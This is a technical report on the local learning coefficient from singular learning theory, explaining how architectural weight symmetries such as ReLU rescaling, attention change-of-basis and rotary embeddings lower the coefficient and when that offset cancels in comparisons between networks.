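# Generic and parameter-dependent weight symmetries in comparisons of the learning coefficient

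## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and what is a weight symmetry?

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how degenerate a neural network's loss is near a particular setting of its weights. The loss is degenerate there if the weights can move in some direction without changing it, at least to leading order. A lower λ means the weights have more of this freedom. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators built for models in which many weight settings make the same predictions. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) adapted Watanabe's coefficient to single trained networks and proposed a way to estimate it by sampling. The work later appeared at a conference as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025).

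Some researchers estimate λ repeatedly while a network trains. The estimates jump at certain moments, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) reports that researchers usually interpret such a jump as the formation of a new piece of internal structure. But an architecture has some degeneracy before training starts. Swapping two neurons, or scaling one neuron up and its output connections down, often changes no predictions. Comparing λ between two networks therefore requires knowing how much of it comes from symmetries like these.

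### The volume law

Let w be the vector of a network's D weights. The population loss L(w) is the average loss over the data distribution, as opposed to the loss on a finite training set. Let w\* be a local minimum of L. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w\*) is zero at w\* and never negative near w\*.

Now choose a small tolerance ε and measure the volume V(ε) of the weights near w\* whose excess loss is at most ε. This volume shrinks to zero along with ε, and λ is the exponent at which it does so:

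V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, and the whole number m, called the multiplicity, determines a slower logarithmic correction. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) derives the law for any analytic loss (one that a power series describes near each point). The derivation uses a theorem of Hironaka, which allows a change of coordinates that turns K into a product of powers. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold.

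An exponent is a more robust basis for comparison than a volume. Stretching the weight space smoothly and invertibly multiplies every small volume by a factor that stays between two positive constants. As Lau and colleagues point out, this changes c but not λ or m. It can also change the volume at any fixed ε.

### Three worked cases

The first example is K = w₁² + … + w_D². The weights with K ≤ ε fill a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(D/2), so λ = D/2 and m = 1. Giving the squares different positive coefficients makes K steeper in some directions than in others, but changes only c. A model with no degeneracy therefore has learning coefficient D/2, whatever its curvature.

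Next, suppose there are ten weights and K is the sum of the squares of only eight of them. Daniel Murfet, one of the inventors of the LLC, uses this example in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024). The other two weights can take any value, so the low-loss region is an eight-dimensional ball multiplied by a two-dimensional sheet. Its volume scales as ε^4, so λ = 4. In cases like this, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises.

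That rule breaks down for K = w₁²·w₂⁴. Lau and colleagues get this excess loss, up to a constant, from a regression model whose slope is w₁·w₂² when the true slope is zero. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the condition K ≤ ε says that |w₁| ≤ √ε / w₂². For |w₂| below ε^(1/4) this is no restriction at all. Adding up the permitted widths gives

V(ε) = 8·ε^(1/4) − 4·ε^(1/2),

and for small ε the ε^(1/4) term dominates, so λ = 1/4.

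Counting flat directions does not give this number, because it ignores how slowly the loss rises, which is as the fourth power of w₂ and the square of w₁. The matrix of second derivatives of K (the Hessian) vanishes at the origin, so by that test both directions are flat and the coefficient should be 0. The set where K is zero is a pair of crossing lines, and a one-dimensional zero set in a two-dimensional space suggests 1/2.

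Watanabe lists two rules that give λ for all three cases without integration. A single weight with K = w^(2k) has λ = 1/(2k). If K is a sum of terms in separate weights, λ is the sum of their coefficients; if K is a product of terms in separate weights, λ is the smallest of their coefficients. A sum of ten squares therefore has λ = 10/2 = 5, a sum of eight squares has λ = 8/2 = 4, and w₁²·w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4, the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4.

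The multiplicity m matters when factors of a product tie for the smallest coefficient. Levine's example is K = a²b², where both factors have coefficient 1/2. The low-loss area on the same square is 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross at the origin. Away from the origin, each line has λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

### Why a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against λ

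Bayesian learning starts with a prior density over weights and reweights it according to how well each setting fits n samples. The result is the posterior. The posterior mass near w\* is proportional to the integral of e^(−nL) over a small neighbourhood, weighted by the prior. Take the constant e^(−nL(w\*)) outside. What remains is the integral of e^(−nK), and the integrand is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is far above it. The integral therefore behaves like V(1/n), which the volume law puts at about n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives the local free energy:

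F ≈ n·L(w\*) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n

This sketch ignores the randomness of the sample. The full theorem replaces L with the loss on the n samples and adds a remainder that stays bounded in probability. Low free energy means high posterior mass, so either a lower loss or a lower λ can give a region more mass.

The number of samples, n, determines how much a difference in loss matters relative to a difference in λ. Suppose the loss looks like a sum of ten squares near one minimum (λ = 5) and eight squares near another (λ = 4), but the second minimum's loss is higher by 0.01. With 100 samples, the loss difference contributes 100 × 0.01 = 1 in favor of the first minimum, and the λ difference contributes log 100, about 4.6, in favor of the second. Most of the posterior therefore sits near the second minimum, which is less accurate but more degenerate. With 1,000 samples, the contributions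 are 10 and about 6.9, so the first minimum is favored. Ignoring the bounded terms, the switch happens at about 650 samples.

Lau and colleagues warn that a lower λ at one of two minima is evidence of greater posterior concentration there only when both minima have the same loss. The theorem is also about Bayesian posteriors, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent. Levine considers it a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way. Much of the interest in λ depends on the answer, although its definition as a volume exponent does not.

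### Weight symmetries and orbits

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and if its Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predictions change as the weights move, is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. When a regular model reproduces the data distribution exactly at a minimum of the loss, it has λ = D/2 and m = 1 there.

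Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, show that every feedforward ReLU network is singular, with a degenerate Fisher matrix at all nontrivial weights. (A ReLU neuron outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise.) One reason is that we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and divide its outgoing weights by α without changing the network function. This works because multiplying a ReLU neuron's total input by α also multiplies its output by α.

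A weight symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the network's output the same on every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes these symmetries using groups. A group is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo, and the orbit of a weight setting is the set of all weight settings that those transformations can produce from it. Rescaling one ReLU neuron normally traces out a curve of equivalent weight settings. Permuting h neurons in a layer produces up to h! separate equivalent weight settings, with no path between them inside the orbit.

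An orbit made of separate copies doesn't change the volume exponent λ at any one copy. If the orbit is instead a curve of equivalent weights, the loss is constant along it, which lowers λ by 1/2. This reduction is the simplest case of what this report will call the offset.

Zhao and colleagues also consider looser symmetries that preserve the loss but change the function. In one example, the training loss depends only on the inner products between a linear network's output vectors, so rotating all the outputs together changes the function but not the loss. Such a rotation makes the loss degenerate, but it is not a weight symmetry in the sense used here.

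### Degeneracy without symmetry

Symmetry and degeneracy are different things. In the interview, when Filan suggests that singular learning theory comes down to symmetries, Murfet accepts this as a first approximation but says that symmetry is "really not a sufficient concept".

A two-weight model from Lau and colleagues shows why. Its excess loss is K = (w₁ − 1)²·(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero along the line w₁ = 1 and at the single point (0, 0). The line is a continuum of equivalent weights, and the loss rises quadratically on either side of it, so λ = 1/2. The origin has no equivalent weights nearby, but K grows there only as the eighth power of the distance. The region around the origin where K ≤ ε is therefore roughly a disc of radius ε^(1/8), whose area scales as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Given enough data, the posterior concentrates near the isolated point rather than along the line.

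In real networks, too, the familiar symmetries seem to account for a small part of the total degeneracy. Lau and colleagues estimated λ at about 1,000 for a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1.9 million weights, trained to classify handwritten digits. D/2 for this network is 950,000, which leaves a gap of about 949,000. If the two layers are about equally wide, the network has some 2,000 hidden neurons, and rescaling them accounts for about 1,000 of that gap. The comparison is rough. A sampling estimate with finite data tends to count nearly flat directions as flat, so an unknown part of the gap may not be exact degeneracy.

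### Two kinds of symmetry and one question

If λ differs between two networks, is the difference due to what they learned, or to how their weights encode functions?

The first answer has some support. Murfet and colleagues argue that λ rises with the complexity of the true function relative to the model, and they found this pattern in experiments with small networks. The qualification "relative to the model" is important, as an example from Lau and colleagues shows. Their model has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from f₁, then λ = 1/2. If they come from f₂, the excess loss near w = 0 scales as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. The lookup table is the more complicated function by any ordinary standard, yet it has the lower coefficient, purely because of the exponent 8 in the encoding.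 The example is contrived, as Lau and colleagues say, since the weights of a real network do more than blend two ready-made functions, but it shows that λ does not measure the complexity of a task in itself.

Symmetries are a less contrived way for the encoding to matter, and they come in two kinds. A generic symmetry is one that the architecture supplies at every weight setting. The standard example is ReLU rescaling, which depends on neither the data nor the loss. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) characterises weight symmetries in general by this independence. Murfet calls generic symmetries "boring".

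A parameter-dependent symmetry exists only at some weight settings. Levine gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros. The network ignores the corresponding neuron in the previous layer, so that neuron's incoming weights can change freely, but only while the column is zero.

A network with three weights can illustrate both kinds of symmetry. It has two inputs, one linear hidden neuron with incoming weights a = (a₁, a₂), and one outgoing weight b, so it multiplies the inputs by the vector b·a. For independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1, squared error against a target vector t gives K = |b·a − t|². Here D/2 is 3/2, and multiplying a by any nonzero number while dividing b by the same number is a generic symmetry.

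| Target | Weights at the minimum | Directions free of loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| t ≠ 0 | b·a = t | 1 (rescaling) | 1 |
| t = 0 | a = 0, b ≠ 0 | 1 (rescaling) | 1 |
| t = 0 | b = 0, a ≠ 0 | 2 (rescaling, and turning a) | 1/2 |

Rescaling lowers the coefficient by 1/2 in every row, so it doesn't affect comparisons between rows. When b = 0, the direction of a is also free to vary, and this parameter-dependent symmetry lowers the coefficient by another 1/2.

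Both networks with t = 0 output zero on every input, yet their coefficients differ. The networks with t ≠ 0 and with a = 0 compute different functions but have the same coefficient. So a difference in λ is neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference in behaviour. λ can still reasonably be read as a sign of internal structure, because a neuron's disconnection on the output side is a fact about the network's internals, and training may have caused it. Whether the disconnection counts as learned structure depends on how the weights arose, which λ alone doesn't show.

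## Which symmetries hold at every weight setting, and how much does each lower the coefficient?

In the three-weight network above, rescaling the hidden neuron lowered λ by 1/2 in every row of the table. Rescaling is one of several generic symmetries, which differ greatly in how many independent directions they have. A single attention head can have thousands, while the permutations of a layer have none, however wide the layer is. Each independent direction lowers the upper bound on the coefficient by 1/2, starting from D/2, so calculating the total reduction in the bound mostly means counting directions.

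### Symmetries of ordinary layers

Two layers with activation function σ compute W₂·σ(W₁x). If an invertible matrix M satisfies σ(Mz) = Mσ(z) for every z, then replacing W₁ by MW₁ and W₂ by W₂M⁻¹ leaves the network function unchanged. Zhao and colleagues obtain many of the symmetries in their survey this way. Which matrices M satisfy the condition depends on σ.

Permuting a layer's neurons commutes with any activation function that acts on each neuron separately and identically, so a layer of h neurons has h! permutation symmetries. Because tanh is odd (tanh(−u) = −tanh(u)), negating a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of h such neurons has 2^h combinations of these sign flips. Both groups are finite, so their dimension is zero.

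ReLU commutes with diagonal matrices that have positive diagonal entries. Each neuron contributes one free number α, so h neurons give h dimensions of rescaling symmetry. Rescaling also works for any other homogeneous activation, where multiplying the input by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. For example, if a neuron outputs the cube of its input, one multiplies its incoming weights by α and divides its outgoing weights by α³. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, point out that rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image, they count one dimension per channel, because all positions of a channel have to share one α.

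If there is no activation function between the two matrices, every invertible M works. When the space between them has r dimensions, M has r² entries that can vary independently, so this change-of-basis symmetry has r² dimensions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, has this symmetry. With inner dimension 8, each adapted matrix contributes 64 dimensions.

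Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that the change-of-basis group already contains permutations, sign flips and rescalings, since these are all invertible matrices. A purely linear layer of r neurons therefore has r² dimensions of symmetry, not r² + r, which would count the r rescaling directions twice.

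Two other symmetries from Zhao and colleagues' list need no compensating change in the next layer. Batch normalisation divides a neuron's total input by its standard deviation over a batch of data, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a positive number has no effect. The softmax function, which converts a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, gives the same result when every score goes up by the same amount. Adding the same vector to every row of the weight matrix in a final softmax layer therefore leaves the output unchanged. If the layer has n inputs, the vector has n entries, so this symmetry has n dimensions.

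### Attention heads and rotary position embeddings

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, the word pieces of a text. An attention head converts the vector x of one token into a query W_Q·x and the vector y of another into a key W_K·y. The dot product of the query and key is a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, then multiplies the result by an output matrix.

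The score equals xᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·y, which depends on the two matrices only through the product W_Qᵀ·W_K. For any invertible matrix M, multiplying W_Q by Mᵀ and W_K by M⁻¹ on the left leaves that product unchanged. If the queries and keys have r coordinates, this gives r² dimensions of symmetry. The value and output matrices also have no nonlinearity between them, so they give another r² if the values have r coordinates too.

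Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million weights. The usual layout at that size has 12 layers with 12 heads each and r = 64, so its 144 heads have 144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 redundant dimensions. The offset is half of this, about 590,000, or roughly 1% of D/2. Some heads have slightly more symmetry than this count includes. For example, a bias vector on the keys adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query, so softmax cancels it and its r entries can change without affecting the output.

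Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which remove most of the query-key symmetry. A rotary embedding groups the r coordinates of each query and key into r/2 planes and rotates each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different frequency for each plane. The score becomes xᵀ·W_Qᵀ·R(τ)·W_K·y, where τ is the distance between the tokens and R(τ) is the combined rotation. Because R(τ) is now between M and M⁻¹, they cancel only if M commutes with R(τ) for every τ.

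*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) identifies the invertible matrices that commute with every R(τ). If we treat each plane as a copy of the complex numbers, R(τ) multiplies the j-th coordinate by e^(iτθⱼ), where θⱼ is its frequency. When all the frequencies differ, such a matrix can only multiply each plane by its own nonzero complex number, which rotates and scales the plane. The group of these matrices has two real dimensions for each of the r/2 planes, or r in total. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) find the same group in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. They also show that the value-output symmetry is unchanged, because no rotation comes between those matrices, and that the older sinusoidal encodings change neither group, because the model adds them to the tokens before attention.

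When r = 64, rotary embeddings reduce the query-key symmetry from 4,096 dimensions to 64. If the 144-head transformer used them, its attention symmetries would have 599,040 dimensions instead of 1,179,648, and the offset would fall by about 290,000.

The number of symmetry dimensions depends on the implementation. If two planes rotate at the same frequency, more matrices commute with the rotation and the symmetry group is larger. Some implementations rotate only part of each vector, and the unrotated coordinates keep their full change-of-basis symmetry. With 48 of 64 coordinates unrotated, the query-key symmetry group has 48² + 16 = 2,320 dimensions, more than half of the 4,096 it would have without rotation.

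Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and value head, shrinks the symmetry group in another way. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for compressing language models, uses the fact that query heads sharing a value head must also share one change of basis on the value side. In a layer with 32 query heads and 8 shared value heads, the value-output group therefore has 8r² dimensions rather than 32r². *GaugeQuant* gives the rotary query-key group only r/2 dimensions because it considers rotations and leaves out stretches, but both count for the learning coefficient.

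| Generic symmetry | Change of weights | Size of the group | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation of h neurons | Reorder neurons together with their weights | h! elements | 0 |
| Sign flips of h tanh neurons | Negate incoming and outgoing weights | 2^h elements | 0 |
| Rescaling of h ReLU neurons | Incoming × α, outgoing ÷ α | h dimensions | h/2 |
| Change of basis between linear maps | W₁ → MW₁, W₂ → W₂M⁻¹ | r² dimensions | r²/2 |
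| Query-key pair, no rotary embedding | W_Q → MᵀW_Q, W_K → M⁻¹W_K | r² dimensions | r²/2 |
| Query-key pair, rotary embedding | The same, with M commuting with R(τ) | r dimensions | r/2 |
| Value-output pair | W_V → MW_V, W_O → W_OM⁻¹ | r² dimensions | r²/2 |

The offsets for the continuous groups assume that the group acts freely, a condition that the derivation below makes precise.

### Deriving the offset

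Suppose a g-dimensional group of symmetries acts freely near the minimum w\*, meaning that every transformation except the identity moves the weights. The orbits near w\* are then g-dimensional surfaces that lie side by side and fill the neighbourhood. The Frobenius theorem of differential geometry gives coordinates (a, z), where the g numbers in a give the position along an orbit and the D − g numbers in z specify which orbit.

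Moving along an orbit doesn't change the network function, so it doesn't change the loss. In the new coordinates, the excess loss depends only on z, and we can write K = k(z). The weights with K ≤ ε combine any a in a fixed box with any z for which k(z) ≤ ε. The box multiplies the volume by a constant, so the exponent depends only on k. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves in general that the change of coordinates doesn't affect the exponent. The coefficient of K is therefore the coefficient of k, a function of D − g variables.

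This also gives an upper bound. Since k has its minimum value of zero at z = 0, a k with bounded second derivatives rises at most quadratically there, so k(z) ≤ C·|z|² for some constant C. The low-loss region then contains a ball of radius √(ε/C) in D − g dimensions, whose volume is proportional to ε^((D−g)/2). A region at least this large has an exponent of at most (D − g)/2. Therefore

λ ≤ (D − g)/2 = D/2 − g/2.

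The term g/2 is the offset.

Equality holds when k rises quadratically in every direction. For a network that fits its target exactly under squared error, this happens when the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, has rank D − g. Correspondingly, *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) states that λ is half the rank of the Jacobian if the quadratic approximation to the excess loss is exact. The three-weight network has D = 3 and g = 1, so its ceiling is 1. λ reaches this ceiling in the first two rows of the network's table and falls below it in the third.

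Free action is a real restriction. Consider a linear network with 2 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. It has 40 weights, but its change-of-basis group has 10² = 100 dimensions, and a 100-dimensional orbit cannot fit into a 40-dimensional space. Many transformations must leave the weights where they are. For matrices W₁ and W₂ that meet in r dimensions, the transformations that fix both of them form a set of dimension (r − rank W₁)·(r − rank W₂), and the orbit has whatever dimension remains:

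r² − (r − rank W₁)·(r − rank W₂).

If both matrices in the example have rank 2, the orbit's dimension is 100 − 8 × 8 = 36. If this dimension is the same for all nearby weights, the derivation works with 36 in place of g. The offset is then 18, so λ = 20 − 18 = 2, half the number of entries in the 2 × 2 matrix that the network computes. In an attention head, r is usually much smaller than the width of the token vectors, so the matrices typically have rank r and the group acts freely.

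Deep linear networks have such symmetries at every hidden layer. *From Global to Local* (2025) benchmarks methods that sample weights near a minimum. It uses these networks because the exact learning coefficient is known from theory at some of their minima. It describes their geometry using a group with one invertible matrix per layer, including the input and output. Changing the basis at the input or output generally changes the network function, so only the hidden layers contribute to the offset.

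### A single ReLU neuron

The smallest example has two weights. Let the network be f(x) = q·ReLU(wx) and the target θ·ReLU(x), with θ above 0. Scale the inputs so that ReLU(x)² has an average of 1. For positive w,

K = (wq − θ)².

The loss is at its minimum everywhere on the curve wq = θ. Rescaling by α moves the weights along this curve.

Suitable coordinates are a = log w and z = wq − θ. Rescaling adds log α to a and leaves z alone, and K is simply z². This particular change of coordinates also preserves area exactly. Along a stretch of valley on which log w increases by ℓ, the volume with K ≤ ε is therefore

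V(ε) = 2ℓ·√ε,

so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every point of the valley. With two weights, D/2 = 1, and the offset of 1/2 accounts for the whole difference.

The curvature, in contrast, varies along the valley. The second derivative of K perpendicular to the valley is 2(w² + q²). For θ = 1, this equals 4 at w = q = 1 and about 200 at w = 10, q = 0.1. By this measure the second point is about fifty times sharper, although the network computes the same function and has the same λ at both points.

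By comparison, a network with a single weight v that computes v·ReLU(x) has excess loss (v − θ)², so D/2 = 1/2 and λ = 1/2. Splitting v into the product wq raises D/2 by 1/2 and introduces an offset of 1/2, which leaves λ unchanged. The offset is subtracted from D/2, not from a coefficient that the function had before the split. Adding g/2 back to λ to "correct for symmetry" therefore puts the redundant weights back into the count.

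Murfet and colleagues work out a matrix version with the model BA, where B is a square H × H matrix and A has H rows and M columns. Near any solution with an invertible B, each choice of B determines A, so the solutions form a surface of dimension H². The network has D = H² + HM weights and λ = HM/2, which is the coefficient of a single matrix with HM entries. B adds H²/2 to D/2, and its symmetry subtracts the same amount, so making B larger would not lower λ here.

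### Rescaling in infinitesimal form

Rescaling by a factor α very close to 1 gives an equation for the derivatives of the network function. Let a ReLU neuron have incoming weights uₖ, bias b and outgoing weights vᵢ. The function f stays the same when these become αuₖ, αb and vᵢ/α. Differentiating with respect to α at α = 1 gives

Σₖ uₖ·∂f/∂uₖ + b·∂f/∂b − Σᵢ vᵢ·∂f/∂vᵢ = 0.

Murfet and colleagues prove this for every hidden neuron of a feedforward ReLU network, on all inputs where the derivatives exist. In the two-weight network, when wx is positive, ∂f/∂w = qx and ∂f/∂q = wx, so w·∂f/∂w − q·∂f/∂q = w·qx − q·wx = 0.

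The equation explains why the Fisher information matrix is singular. For regression with Gaussian noise, that matrix is, up to a constant, the average of (∂f/∂wᵢ)·(∂f/∂wⱼ) over inputs. Let t be the vector with entries uₖ, b and −vᵢ in the positions of the neuron's weights and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of f is perpendicular to t on every input, so multiplying the Fisher matrix by t gives zero. This argument doesn't use the labels or the loss, so it applies at every weight setting, not only at minima. The one exception is when the neuron's weights are all zero, because then t = 0.

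At a minimum where the network reproduces the target exactly, the Hessian of K is proportional to the Fisher matrix, so it has the same null direction and its determinant is zero. The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a Gaussian and divides by this determinant, so Murfet and colleagues conclude that it is never valid at such a minimum of a nontrivial ReLU network.

A network with H hidden neurons has H such vectors t, one for each neuron. Suppose a linear combination of them with coefficients cⱼ equals zero. The weight connecting neuron k to neuron j appears in both of their vectors with opposite signs, so cⱼ = cₖ if that weight is nonzero. If neuron j has a nonzero bias, or a nonzero connection to an input or output, then cⱼ = 0. The vectors are therefore independent unless, for some group of neurons, every bias and every weight connecting the group to anything outside it is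 zero. Except in that unusual case, the Jacobian has rank at most D − H.

Deng and colleagues report that earlier mathematical work showed that this bound is tight for fully connected ReLU networks whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. Some weight settings in these networks therefore have no degeneracy beyond rescaling. Trained networks seem to be very far from such settings, judging by Lau and colleagues' estimate for the digit classifier.

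Watanabe's volume law assumes an analytic loss, but the loss of a ReLU network need not be analytic. Murfet and colleagues give an example with a single bias b in which K has two continuous derivatives but not three. The offset derivation still holds, because it requires only a smooth symmetry along which K is constant. It reduces the problem from D variables to D − g, whatever form the loss takes in the remaining variables.

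### Why permutations and sign flips leave λ unchanged

Separate copies of a minimum don't change the coefficient at any one of them, but they do add up if one considers the whole weight space at once. Suppose a layer's h neurons all differ from one another, and the prior treats every neuron alike. The region around each of the h! copies then has the same posterior mass. The total mass is h! times the mass near one copy, and taking minus the logarithm gives

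F_global = F_local − log h!.

This constant doesn't depend on the number of samples n, so it changes neither the λ·log n term nor the multiplicity. For a tanh layer, the sign flips contribute another constant, −h·log 2.

Permutations lower the global free energy by the constant log h!, but they do not change the exponent λ. Treating this constant as part of λ can produce a large error. For h = 1,000, log h! is about 5,912, and with n = 60,000 samples, log n is about 11. Someone who computed the global free energy, subtracted the loss term and divided by log n would get a coefficient that is too low by about 540. With six million samples, the error would be about 380, and it would go to zero as n grew. Taking the difference between the free energies at two values of n cancels the constant, and a calculation that stays near one minimum doesn't include it.

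Deng and colleagues find the same division between continuous and finite symmetries in a different measure of complexity. The covering number of a class of functions is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the class, where the distance between two functions is their largest difference on any input. For ReLU networks with D bounded weights, H hidden neurons and hidden layers of width at least two, they prove an upper bound of the form

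(C/G)·ε^(−(D−H)),

where C is a constant and G is the total number of neuron permutations. Rescaling lowers the exponent by one for each neuron, and permutations only divide the bound by a constant. Their lower bound has the same exponent, so no cleverer argument could reduce it further. The covering number describes everything an architecture can compute, without reference to any data or minimum. Half its exponent, (D − H)/2, is the ceiling that rescaling places on λ.

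The argument about copies assumes that the copies are distinct. If two neurons have identical weights, swapping them changes nothing, so there are fewer copies. Such weights may also have an additional continuous symmetry, but that symmetry is parameter-dependent.

### An exact value for polynomial networks

So far (D − g)/2 is only a ceiling. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves that for a class of polynomial networks λ equals it. These networks have no biases, and each hidden neuron outputs a fixed power of its total input. Their generic symmetries are permutations and rescalings, so the group's dimension g is the number of hidden neurons. Writing d = D − g, the theorem gives

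λ = d/2 and m = 1.

The theorem has conditions on both the target function and the weights that compute it. In the earlier paper *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, Graziani (2026) calls a weight setting full if every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, and no two neurons in a layer have proportional incoming weights. The symmetry group acts freely on full weights. Rescaling a neuron changes its incoming weights because they are not all zero, and a permutation combined with rescaling could restore the original weights only if two neurons had proportional incoming weights.

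A full weight setting is good if the Jacobian there has rank d, the largest rank the symmetries allow. The theorem requires that full weights inside the allowed region can produce the target exactly, and that the target is neither a function computed by non-full weights nor a limit of such functions. It also requires that every real weight setting in the allowed region that produces the target is good.

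The proof follows the offset derivation. Near good weights the Jacobian's rank is constant, so one can choose coordinates in which the network function depends on exactly d of them, and does so linearly. The excess loss then lies between two constant multiples of a sum of d squares, so λ = d/2. The condition covers all weights that produce the target because Graziani's λ is global, meaning it is the smallest of the local coefficients, and a single point with a smaller local coefficient would lower it. Good weights stay good under every symmetry, so it is enough to check one weight setting from each orbit.

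Graziani's smallest example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two squaring neurons each, and two outputs. It has 12 weights and 4 hidden neurons, so d = 8. The target's two outputs are (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². Three separate orbits of weights compute this function, and all the weights on them are good. No generic symmetry maps one orbit to another. The theorem gives λ = 4, compared with D/2 = 6. Having three orbits instead of one does not change λ, because λ is the smallest local coefficient and all three orbits have the same one. Permuted copies leave λ unchanged for the same reason. One might have expected a lower coefficient here because the target is, algebraically, a singular point of the set of functions that the architecture can compute.

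For some architectures all full weights are good, so none need checking. One is a network with a single hidden layer, neurons of power three or higher, at least as many inputs as hidden neurons, and at least as many hidden neurons as outputs. For deeper networks Graziani relies on a theorem by Kohn and colleagues, which requires the power to exceed 9·(h(h − 1))^(L−1), where L is the number of weight matrices and h is the largest width after the input layer. With two hidden layers of width 2, as in the example above, the power must be above 36. With width 10 it must be above 72,900, far higher than an engineer would use. The theorem doesn't cover the squaring network, so Graziani had to find all the weights that compute its target and check them directly.

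Of these conditions, the upper bound (D − g)/2 requires only a free group action and an excess loss that rises at most quadratically. Equality also depends on the Jacobian's rank. Graziani proves that λ is less than d/2 at full weights where the rank is below d, even though the generic symmetries are unchanged.

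## When does the offset cancel between two networks?

It helps to write the coefficient as its ceiling minus a shortfall s(w):

λ(w) = (D − g)/2 − s(w).

The shortfall collects all the degeneracy that generic symmetries don't account for. Subtracting this equation for one weight setting from the same equation for another gives

λ(w₁) − λ(w₂) = s(w₂) − s(w₁),

and the offset has disappeared. This works when both weight settings belong to the same architecture, so that they share D and the symmetry group, and when the orbits near w₁ have the same dimension as the orbits near w₂. The two networks may have different losses, compute different functions and come from different datasets.

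Checkpoints of one training run usually meet the condition, because training changes the weights but not D or the group. So a jump in λ between two checkpoints normally can't come from rescaling or from a change of basis in an attention head. Runs with different training settings usually meet the condition too. *The Local Learning Coefficient* reports estimates for ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on the CIFAR10 photographs with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates. Every run used the same architecture, so these differences come from the shortfall unless some orbits collapsed during training.

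### Networks of different width or activation

A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 1 output and no biases has 1,100 weights, so D/2 is 550. If the neurons are ReLUs, rescaling contributes 100 dimensions and lowers the ceiling by half that, to 500. If they are tanh neurons, the generic symmetries are all finite and the ceiling stays at 550. If a ReLU network and a tanh network both reach their ceilings, their learning coefficients differ by 50, regardless of the data.

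That 50 is a real difference between the architectures, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to training. Near a typical weight setting, changing the weights can change the ReLU network's function in at most 1,000 independent ways.

Comparing shortfalls instead of coefficients does not correct for architecture when the widths differ. Suppose we add a spare ReLU neuron to a trained network, with ordinary incoming weights and an outgoing weight q of zero. The neuron adds 11 weights and one rescaling symmetry, so the ceiling rises by 5. But λ typically rises by only 1/2, because the loss rises quadratically in q and the ten incoming weights don't affect the loss when q is zero. The shortfall then grows by 4.5 even though the network still computes the same function.

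Equal offsets don't make two activations equivalent either. Tanh and swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, have no continuous generic symmetry, so neither has an offset to cancel. Yet *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives different upper bounds for tanh-type and swish-type networks with surplus neurons. The bounds depend on which derivatives of the activation are nonzero at zero, and for tanh only the odd-order ones are.

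### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Transformers rescale each token's vector before a layer processes it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, then divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, Chun (2026) proves that the two lead to different learning coefficients in the next layer, although engineers often treat them as interchangeable.

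The theorem concerns a single linear layer that multiplies a d-dimensional input x by an m × d matrix W. The targets come from a matrix W\* of the same shape, and the loss is squared error. If the inputs span a subspace of dimension d_s, then

λ = m·d_s/2.

The excess loss is the average of |(W − W\*)x|². It rises quadratically along the m·d_s directions of W that act on the subspace and is constant along the others.

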